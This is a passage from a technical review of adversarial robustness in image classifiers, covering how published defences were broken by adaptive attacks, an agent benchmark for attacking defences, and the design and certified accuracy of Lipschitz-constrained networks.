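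MMA is a form of adversarial training, and its claim held up better in the ℓ2 norm. At a budget of 0.5, its accuracy under attack was 66.1%, compared with a claimed 66.2%. The Max-Mahalanobis loss appears twice in the table, and nearly all its robustness seems to come from adversarial training. Combining the loss with adversarial training gave 43.5%, close to the 44.0% of ordinary adversarial training, though the combination used a smaller network.

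Only LLR clearly beat ordinary adversarial training, and it did about as well as TRADES, which reached 53.1%. LLR was also the only one of 49 deterministic models whose claimed robust accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. Qin and colleagues had already tested their own LLR network with 200 steps of PGD from 180 starting points, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

Jacobian training, by Chan and colleagues (2020), uses a second network to make the classifier's gradients look like natural images. Robust networks often have such gradients, but copying their appearance doesn't directly limit their size. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss was enough to reduce accuracy to 2.1%. Square Attack left it at 71%, which shows that a gradient-free attack used alone can greatly overestimate robustness.

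### Why the Max-Mahalanobis defence failed

In a network trained with the Max-Mahalanobis loss, each class's score depends on how far the image's features are from that class's fixed centre. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. A gap that large makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, as in the example above. In Croce and Hein's tests, the defence still classified 89.5% of images correctly under the cross-entropy attack but none under the DLR attack.

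Rescaling the scores solved only part of the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues divided them by a large constant, the network's accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%. They then dropped cross-entropy and aimed at the centres themselves, minimising

‖φ(x) − μ_i‖₂²

for each wrong class i in turn, where φ(x) is the image's features and μ_i the centre of class i. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

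This was possible partly because the centre loss does not limit how steeply the features change with the input. In the earlier example with ten centres, the features had to move at least 7.45 to change the label. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so an average slope of 4.3 along the perturbation is enough.

### A deliberately discontinuous network

Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to stop gradient-based attacks by making the network discontinuous. Their k-Winners-Take-All activation keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer contains the values 5.00 and 4.99 and keeps only the larger. Raising the second value by 0.02 changes the output from (5.00, 0) to (0, 5.01), a jump of about 7. Such a network generally has no finite Lipschitz constant, whereas the smoothness-based defences are designed to keep that constant small.

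The gradient at any point describes the score only within a tiny plateau, and the score jumps at the plateau's edge. PGD therefore did poorly even when Tramèr and colleagues ran it for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall trend. A hundred such steps reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to zero.

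For an adversarially trained network with the k-Winners-Take-All activation, accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves without this activation. The activation had also weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak adversarial examples. AutoAttack lowered another k-Winners-Take-All network's accuracy from a claimed 52.4% to 18.5%. A longer run of Square Attack lowered it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so even AutoAttack had overestimated the network's robustness.

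Xiao and colleagues also tested adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues consider this a weak test, because two networks with the same design can still differ a lot internally. Transfer can still work against deployed systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on public models to fool commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

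Athalye and colleagues had already found masking in seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference. They distinguished three causes and found a way around each:

- If a defence contains a step with no useful derivative, the attacker runs it unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients.
- If a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
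- If a very long computation makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through it.

These techniques completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. Ordinary adversarial training did not rely on masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The k-Winners-Take-All network belongs to the first group, but its designers removed the useful derivative on purpose.

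Athalye and colleagues needed new techniques to break the 2018 defences. By 2020 nearly all designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 that they examined, using existing tools. They concluded that the problem was now in how designers carried out these tests, often reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

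### Parseval networks and spectral penalties

There is much less evidence for methods that constrain the weights. Cisse and colleagues tested Parseval networks only with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. They wanted to imitate an attacker who does not know the network, since examples made this way often transfer between networks. Their largest changes had about 1/45 of the image's Euclidean norm. If pixel values are typically around half the brightness range, this is roughly three brightness levels per value, compared with the eight that are now standard.

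At that size, a Parseval network scored 69.1% on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary network scored 67.2%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where they scored 41.2% and 34.5%. The Parseval network lost its advantage when both networks also used adversarial training. The two then scored about the same on CIFAR-10 (84.5% for the Parseval network and 84.9% for the ordinary one), but the Parseval network did much worse on CIFAR-100 (39.6% against 51.8%).

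Nobody seems to have published an attack designed specifically for Parseval networks. *Deep Defense* (2018) tested Parseval training with the one-step attack and DeepFool, which searches for a nearby decision boundary. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) added standard PGD on CIFAR-10 and found its own regulariser more robust than Parseval training. Neither paper adapted its attacks to the defence.

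Yoshida and Miyato made no claim about how their spectral penalty performs under attack, so others had no claim to re-test. The closest to a strong test of such penalties is Liang and Huang's experiment on networks with restrained layer norms. Accuracy under AutoAttack was close to zero at half the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, suggest why global penalties might do so little. Even an ideal robust classifier's output changes sharply between classes. These changes determine its global Lipschitz constant, so penalizing that constant mainly affects regions that contain no images.

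They also show that adversarial training can act as a penalty on the slope near the images. Where a network is linear, finding the small change that moves the scores most amounts to finding the largest singular value of its Jacobian. PGD does this much as power iteration does, by repeatedly passing a change forward through the network and the result back. Training the network to reduce this movement therefore penalises the slope in its steepest direction at that image. The equivalence is exact for a loss that compares the scores of the original and altered images, but most adversarial training uses a different loss.

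### Gradient penalties with smooth activations

The strongest evidence for a penalty at the original images comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet by minimising

0.8 × loss + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels‖₁,

where ε is the 4/255 budget, σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values. This norm matches an ℓ∞ attacker. If the loss is nearly linear around the image, changing every pixel value by ε in the most harmful direction raises the loss by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The penalty is therefore proportional to the damage that a linear approximation predicts.

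| Training on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training, three steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

Training with the penalty used no altered images. At the standard budget, it achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took about 63% as long per batch. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points.

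Earlier gradient penalties had done much worse. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, gradient regularisation reached only 21% accuracy under a fairly weak attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to the activation function. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape, and trained every version the same way.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: ordinary accuracy | Gradient penalty: under AutoAttack | Adversarial training: under AutoAttack |
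|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation raised accuracy under attack by about 23 points with the gradient penalty, but by only one or two with adversarial training. Reducing the penalty during training requires calculating how the slope at an image depends on the weights. In a ReLU network, the slope jumps at the edges of the linear regions, and the calculation leaves out the jump that occurs when a change in the weights moves an edge across the image. A smooth activation spreads the jump over a range of inputs, so the calculation includes it.

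Smoothness also makes the slope at an image a better guide to the slope nearby. This may explain why penalising the slope at the training images worked here, while other defences that act only at those images failed. However, training needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a very low learning rate at the start. Without them, accuracy fell sharply even in smooth networks.

The network's robustness does not appear to come from gradient masking. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and the DLR loss, which is unaffected by the scale of the logits. In a separate test with 100 steps of PGD, accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the perturbation budget grew, as expected when gradients are not masked. The gap in accuracy to adversarial training stayed below ten percentage points even at a budget of 32/255. However, none of these attacks was designed for this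 particular defence, and nobody has proved a certified radius for the network.

A second experiment trained the direction of the network's gradients to match the edges in each image, without constraining their size. This network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255. The result is surprising because Jacobian training, which also tried to make gradients resemble images, failed. The two experiments used different datasets, budgets and architectures, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

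### Automating the search for attacks

AutoAttack's figures are upper limits on robustness, and later attacks have lowered many of them. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built combinations of attacks automatically in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the most additional images per step. They built two combinations, one for each norm, and ran them on 45 leading defences from the RobustBench leaderboard. For 29 of these defences, they measured a lower accuracy than anyone had before.

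Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. Language models can now do part of that analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. An AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the usual ℓ∞ bound. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is below half its ordinary accuracy.

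In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, the best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 implementations (21%). In the July version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and a combination of agents broke 37%. On the teaching exercises, Opus 4 broke 79% and the combination 87%. These models are more than a year old, so current agents would probably do better.

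The benchmark measures the attacker's skill, so an unbroken defence is not necessarily robust. Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures came before the attack itself. It got 31 of the 51 implementations to run in the required form and made 22 of those differentiable. A one-step attack then worked on 13, and PGD on 11. None of the models tested in March broke any of the 16 defences written for the old first version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because they kept calling functions that do not exist in that version.

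## How can a network be built with a known Lipschitz constant?

If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, its score margin on each input can be used to prove robustness, which no number of failed attacks can do. The simplest way to get a known constant is to build every layer so that it cannot enlarge a change to its input, which keeps the constant of the whole network at 1 or below. It is hard to do this while still letting the scores vary enough with the input to classify well.

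### What goes wrong with ReLU

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, illustrate the problem with the function |x|. Its slope is −1 or 1 everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Two ReLU units compute it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). In the ℓ∞ norm, a matrix can stretch a vector by at most the largest sum of absolute values in any of its rows. That is 1 for the column and 2 for the row, so the layer-product bound is 2. Dividing the output by 2 lowers the bound to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2, and its certificates are half as large as they should be.

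No other ReLU network does better. To prove this, Huster and colleagues give every function of one variable a number, its variability:

variability = total change in slope + |slope at the far left| + |slope at the far right|.

A straight line with slope 1 has variability 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, while |x| has 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Applying a ReLU never increases the variability, and a weight matrix with ℓ∞ norm k multiplies the largest variability among its inputs by at most k. If a network has a layer-product bound of k and its input has variability 2, its output has variability at most 2k. Computing |x| therefore requires k to be at least 2.

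The gap grows with every bend in the function. A zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1 at nine corners has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its variability is 20, so its layer-product bound must be at least 10. Bounding two neighbouring layers together gives the correct value of 1 for |x|, but still gives 2 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), as LipSDP does.

Huster and colleagues extend their limit to the ℓ2 norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This assumption is false, because the column (1, 1) has a spectral norm of √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove a separate theorem for the ℓ2 case in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. If a ReLU network has one output, no weight matrix with a spectral norm above 1, and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, then the network is linear.

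The proof traces the gradient back from the output to the input. No layer can increase the gradient's norm, and each ReLU sets the gradient to zero at units that are off. The gradient can therefore keep its full norm only if every unit that affects the output is on, but a network whose units never switch off is a linear function.

Real networks show the same tension. When Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a Lipschitz constant capped at 10, the steepest slope at the training images was only about 8. Up to about a tenth of the units were on for every image, so they acted linearly. Huster and colleagues penalised the layer-product bound in small MNIST networks and found that a stronger penalty eventually stopped enlarging the certified region even on the training images, so the networks were underfitting.

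### Sorting instead of switching off

Anil and colleagues' remedy is GroupSort, an activation that rearranges values instead of deleting them. It divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax and turns (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting never moves two inputs further apart, so GroupSort's Lipschitz constant is 1. It also preserves the gradient's length during backpropagation because it only reorders the entries.

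MaxMin can compute |x| with a layer-product bound of 1:

1. Multiply x by the column (1/√2, −1/√2), which has a spectral norm of 1. This gives (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. Apply MaxMin, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. Multiply by the row (1/√2, −1/√2), which also has a spectral norm of 1. This gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

The weights must preserve the gradient too. A matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.1 satisfies the norm limit but shrinks the gradient tenfold in one direction, and several such layers can make it vanish. Anil and colleagues therefore use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1. They proved that this costs nothing for the functions at issue: if a norm-limited network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace all its weight matrices with orthogonal ones without changing its output. (For a rectangular matrix, "orthogonal" here means that either its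 rows or its columns are perpendicular and have length 1.)

To make a matrix orthogonal, they repeat the step

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)),

which changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. This is the Parseval update with β = ½ instead of 0.0003, and Anil and colleagues repeat it two or three times at each training step and 15 or more times at the end.

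One experiment compared activations on a task where the best 1-Lipschitz function is a cone with slope 1 and the best possible score is 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU scored 0.51, MaxMin 0.87 and full sorting 1.00. With 512 inputs, ReLU fell to 0.46 and MaxMin to 0.72, while full sorting stayed at 1.00. Adding layers helped MaxMin much more than ReLU. The task favours activations that preserve the gradient, since its solution has slope 1 everywhere. Full sorting is also often harder to train than MaxMin.

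Anil and colleagues also proved that MaxMin networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on a bounded region. The proof combines two facts about these networks with a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating functions. First, a MaxMin network can match any two points that a 1-Lipschitz function could pass through. Second, a larger network can run any two of these networks side by side and use MaxMin to output the maximum or minimum of their results.

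The theorem applies to networks that limit the ℓ∞ norm of the hidden layers' weights, while most certified networks limit the spectral norm. The side-by-side construction fails with a spectral norm limit, because stacking two matrices with spectral norm 1 can produce a matrix with spectral norm √2. Anil and colleagues did not settle whether the theorem also holds for these networks, although they found no 1-Lipschitz function that the networks failed to approximate in practice.

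### Residual layers

ReLU works well after all if the layer subtracts its output from the input. An ordinary residual layer, which adds instead, can double a change. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid this with the convex potential layer (CPL):

x → x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. This is a step of gradient descent on a convex, bowl-shaped function. Two points that both move downhill in the same bowl don't move apart unless the steps are so long that they overshoot. In one dimension, if the slope of the bowl changes at a rate between 0 and K, a step of size 2/K gives the layer a slope between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1. With many inputs, the layer's Jacobian is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1 for the same reason.

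A single hidden unit is enough to reproduce MaxMin. Take W = (−1, 1)/√2, with b = 0, and apply the layer to the input (a, b′). The hidden unit computes ReLU(b′ − a)/√2, and the output is

(a + ReLU(b′ − a), b′ − ReLU(b′ − a)) = (max(a, b′), min(a, b′)).

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use this identity to prove that residual ReLU networks can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Any piecewise-linear function can be written as a maximum of minima of linear functions, which the residual layers can compute by comparing two values at a time.

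Murari and colleagues' first theorem puts no separate limit on the input layer's weights but requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce. In practice, designers limit the norm of the input layer to 1, a choice Murari and colleagues say their theory does not cover. Their second theorem adds constrained matrices between the residual layers and gives explicit limits for every layer. Its networks need only d + 3 values per layer for d inputs, because each layer keeps a copy of the input and adds one linear piece at a time to a running maximum or minimum.

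A classifier outputs several scores, so neither theorem fully settles what certified classifiers can represent. Murari and colleagues extend the first theorem to several outputs, but the approximating networks may then have Lipschitz constants above 1.

### Building orthogonal matrices

Training changes weights freely, so an orthogonal matrix would not normally stay orthogonal. One solution is to train an unconstrained matrix θ as usual and compute the layer's weights from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. For a fully connected layer, the weights need to be computed only once after training, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

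Two of the formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that transposing it reverses all its signs:

- Cayley transform: W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹
- matrix exponential: W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

For example, suppose θ has 0.5 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and the Cayley transform gives a matrix with rows

(0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

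Each row has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the two rows are perpendicular. The matrix rotates vectors by 53° and preserves their length. The exponential of the same A is a rotation by 0.5 radians, or 29°, in the opposite direction.

The Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, which rules out reflections. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) gives a slightly longer formula that extends the transform to rectangular matrices. The exponential is an infinite series, so software must truncate it, and the result is only approximately orthogonal.

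Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use reflections instead. Their block reflector (BRO) is

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is an unconstrained matrix with fewer columns than rows. It reverses every vector in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors alone. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), and sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2). The formula needs no approximating series and only a small matrix inverse. But a block reflector is always symmetric, so one layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. If V were square and invertible, W would be −I whatever V contained, and the layer could learn nothing.

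### Rescaling instead of orthogonalising

An almost-orthogonal layer (AOL), which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, skips the inverse and only rescales columns. As Brau and colleagues set out in their tutorial, it divides column i of θ by √Dᵢ, where

Dᵢ = Σⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ|.

If θ has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), its singular values are 4 and 2. Then θᵀθ has rows (10, 6) and (6, 10), so D is 16 for both columns. Dividing the columns of θ by 4 gives a matrix with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) and singular values of 1 and 0.5.

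The result never stretches a vector. The squared length ‖θx‖² is the sum of (θᵀθ)ᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j. Since |xᵢxⱼ| is at most (xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2, this sum is at most Σ Dᵢxᵢ². Dividing each column i of θ by √Dᵢ turns this bound into Σ xᵢ², the squared length of the layer's input.

If the columns of θ are perpendicular, the off-diagonal entries of θᵀθ are zero and the rescaled matrix is exactly orthogonal. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1 becomes the identity, whereas dividing it by its spectral norm would leave entries of 1 and 0.25. The layer shrinks its inputs least when the columns are perpendicular, so training should push them in that direction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that AOL layers do end up nearly orthogonal.

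The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), by Araujo and colleagues (2023), combines this rescaling with a residual layer:

x → x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b).

It gives each hidden unit its own step size, while CPL uses one for the whole layer. Unlike CPL, it doesn't need to estimate a spectral norm, which power iteration tends to underestimate.

### Why convolutions are harder

Making a convolution's filters orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal, because neighbouring filter positions overlap. One could instead write the convolution as a single large matrix and orthogonalise that, but for 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536, which is far too large to invert at every training step.

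The Fourier transform, which Szegedy and colleagues used to bound AlexNet's layers, breaks this matrix into 1,024 separate matrices of size 64 × 64, one per frequency. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, apply the Cayley transform to each of them. The method works as follows:

1. Transform the image and the filters into frequencies.
2. Turn each frequency's small matrix into an orthogonal one. (Its entries are complex numbers, so the exact term is "unitary".)
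3. Multiply the image's channels at each frequency by that matrix.
4. Transform back to pixels.

The Fourier transform preserves length when suitably scaled, so the whole layer preserves length if every small matrix does. The computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so splitting up the calculation reduces the work about a millionfold in this example. Lai and colleagues use the same procedure with block reflectors.

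One drawback is that the resulting filters can be as large as the image, so the network has to keep computing with frequencies even after training. Another is that the convolution is circular, so a filter that runs off the right edge continues from the left. Lai and colleagues reduce this effect by padding the image with zeros. A stride of 2 discards positions and cannot be inverted, so Trockman and Kolter first rearrange each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels, which halves the width and height without losing any values.

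Other methods work directly on pixels. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), by Singla and Feizi (2021), applies the exponential series by running a skew-symmetric convolution several times and adding up the results. It must repeat this for every new image, and stopping the series early can push the Lipschitz constant above 1. AOL also has a convolutional version, which rescales the filters and then runs as a normal convolution.

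### Keeping the weights orthogonal during training

Hu and colleagues drop the formula and train the orthogonal matrix W itself. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. An ordinary step, W − ηG, generally gives a matrix that is not orthogonal. They instead keep only the part of the gradient that corresponds to a rotation and then apply that rotation:

A = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2, W ← W exp(−ηA).

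The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. Adding the change in a straight line would work less well. In two dimensions, a straight step of size 0.1 stretches every vector by 0.5%, so a thousand such steps would stretch them about 145-fold.

Computing an exact exponential at every step would be slow, but large networks train with small steps, for which a few terms of the series are enough. When the norm of the update is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2, where A now stands for the whole update. This stretches no vector by more than about one part in a million. For larger updates, they use more terms. The errors still accumulate, so Hu and colleagues reset all singular values to exactly 1 after each pass through the training data. SOC needs more terms because it takes the exponential of the weights, which are not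 small.

They also adapt Lookahead, a method that steadies training by averaging the current weights with earlier ones. The average of two orthogonal matrices may not be orthogonal (I and −I average to the zero matrix), so they return to the earlier matrix and apply half of the rotation accumulated since then.

This approach works for matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolutional filters. Hu and colleagues therefore replace convolutions in their network, LipNeXt, with shifts that move some channels one position up, down, left or right, which carries information between pixels. They justify this with a theorem that a circular convolution on a single channel, with a stride of 1, preserves the length of every input only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and may reverse its sign.

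This is easy to check for a filter (a, b, c) on a long row of pixels. To preserve length, the filter must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. A shift of two positions gives ac = 0, and a shift of one gives ab + bc = 0, so only one entry can be non-zero. The theorem as stated has exceptions when the filter is as wide as the image. On a row of three pixels, for example, the filter (1/3, −2/3, −2/3) also preserves length because the shifted copies wrap around. Ordinary small filters on larger images are not affected.

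The theorem applies only to channels that do not mix, so LipNeXt mixes them with orthogonal matrices. Each block does the following:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels in each of the four directions and leave the rest in place.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ, then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add a constant vector.
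5. Replace three quarters of the values with their absolute values.

Without the shift, R and Rᵀ would cancel out. The absolute value preserves the gradient's length, as MaxMin does. Taking the absolute value of half the channels is equivalent to MaxMin, because rotating (a, b) by 45° gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, and taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives the maximum and minimum of a and b.

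LipNeXt has the same overall layout as recent image networks but leaves out attention, the central operation of transformers. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt's blocks use only real-valued matrix products and shifts, so they run well in 16-bit arithmetic, unlike Fourier methods, which need complex numbers. This allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with one to two billion parameters.

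### Losses that widen the certified radius

A 1-Lipschitz network's certified radii may still be tiny. To certify a radius ε, the network needs a score margin of at least √2 Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, a common target, that is about 0.2. The losses below all encourage such margins but differ in how strongly they keep rewarding larger margins on images that are already certified.

A hinge loss, max(0, √2 Lε − margin), is zero for an image once it is certified at the target radius ε. Lipschitz-margin training, by Tsuzuku and colleagues, is a smoother alternative. It subtracts √2 Lε from the correct class's score during training and then applies cross-entropy, so a prediction counts as correct only if it is certified. They calculate L as a bound from the current weights, so training can enlarge the certified radius by widening the margin or lowering L.

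Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so certified images keep some influence. How much depends on the temperature t by which the scores are divided. With two classes and a target margin of 0.2, the loss falls at these rates per unit of extra margin:

| Score margin | Certified radius | Hinge loss | Lipschitz-margin, t = 1 | Lipschitz-margin, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
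| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.0003 |

At t = 1, an image certified to five times the target radius still has more than half as much influence as an image lying on the decision boundary. At t = 0.1, it has almost none. Béthune and colleagues described this trade-off, although they multiplied the scores by their temperature instead of dividing by it.

GloRo, by Leino and colleagues (2021), adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2 Lε. If √2 Lε is 0.2 and an image has scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the extra class scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and wins, so the network abstains. An image is certified when the extra class loses. Training applies cross-entropy to all the classes, including the extra one, so widening the margin continues to lower the loss even after the image is certified. In the two-class example at t = 1, the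 loss falls at a rate of 0.69 per unit of margin when the margin is 0, and 0.45 when it is 1.

EMMA, from Hu and colleagues' 2023 work, adjusts the scores of all the wrong classes before applying cross-entropy, by an amount that changes during training. Certified images therefore still have some influence on training here too. For LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues later set EMMA's largest training radius to 1.5 times the radius used in testing.

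Singla and colleagues (2022) subtracted a multiple of the score margin from the loss for every correctly classified image. This term rewards extra margin at the same rate however large the margin already is. Lai and colleagues object that the term can dominate training and that its gradient jumps at the decision boundary, from zero for misclassified images to full strength for barely correct ones.

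Their own logit annealing loss instead pushes less for a larger margin as an image's margin grows well past the target. They reason that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and cannot give every image a large margin, so training should not use that capacity on images that are already safe. That premise is doubtful for CIFAR-10, where one of Prach and Lampert's networks certified nearly all its training images at a radius of 1. It is more plausible for harder datasets, since Hu and colleagues note that earlier Lipschitz networks often underfitted even CIFAR-100.

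## How much robustness do Lipschitz networks guarantee?

The best guarantees from a Lipschitz network cover most CIFAR-10 images, but only against very small changes. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues reported a LipNeXt network that labels 92.7% of the test images correctly and certifies 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet, their two-billion-parameter networks certify 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. Nobody appears to have published better figures for a Lipschitz network since. These figures assume exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can make such certificates false.

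### How far the certified radii reach

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is about 0.14. Within it, an attacker can change one colour value by up to 36 brightness levels, or at most 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one level each, since √1,296 = 36. The usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about twelve times as long.

An ℓ2 certificate also implies a weaker ℓ∞ one. If none of an input's d values changes by more than ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most ε√d, so a certified radius r covers every ℓ∞ change up to r/√d. The table gives this limit in brightness levels, assuming 224 × 224 pixels for ImageNet photographs.

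| Certified ℓ2 radius | As a length | ℓ∞ change covered, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ change covered, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.14 | 0.65 levels | 0.09 levels |
| 72/255 | 0.28 | 1.3 levels | 0.19 levels |
| 108/255 | 0.42 | 1.9 levels | 0.28 levels |
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 levels | 0.66 levels |

The usual ℓ∞ budgets are eight levels for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. On ImageNet, even an ℓ2 radius of 1 does not cover an attacker who changes every pixel value by one level.

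### Certified accuracy since 2021

The table shows certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. LiResNet is a residual network that penalises the Lipschitz constants of its blocks, and BRONet is built from Lai and colleagues' block reflectors.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | 8 million | 77.0% | 58.4% | – | – |
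| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet (2023) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images added | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images added | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

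Progress has been much faster at the smallest radius than at the largest. When neither network is trained on generated images, the AOL network from 2022 still certifies more images at a radius of 108/255 than LipNeXt does, though AOL's ordinary accuracy is 13 points lower.

The choice of layer now matters less than the training data. Adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 percentage points at 36/255 and by 12 at 108/255. When Lai and colleagues compared seven ways of bounding the layers, all with generated images, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley transform reached 77.7%, compared with 61.4% in a smaller network in 2021.

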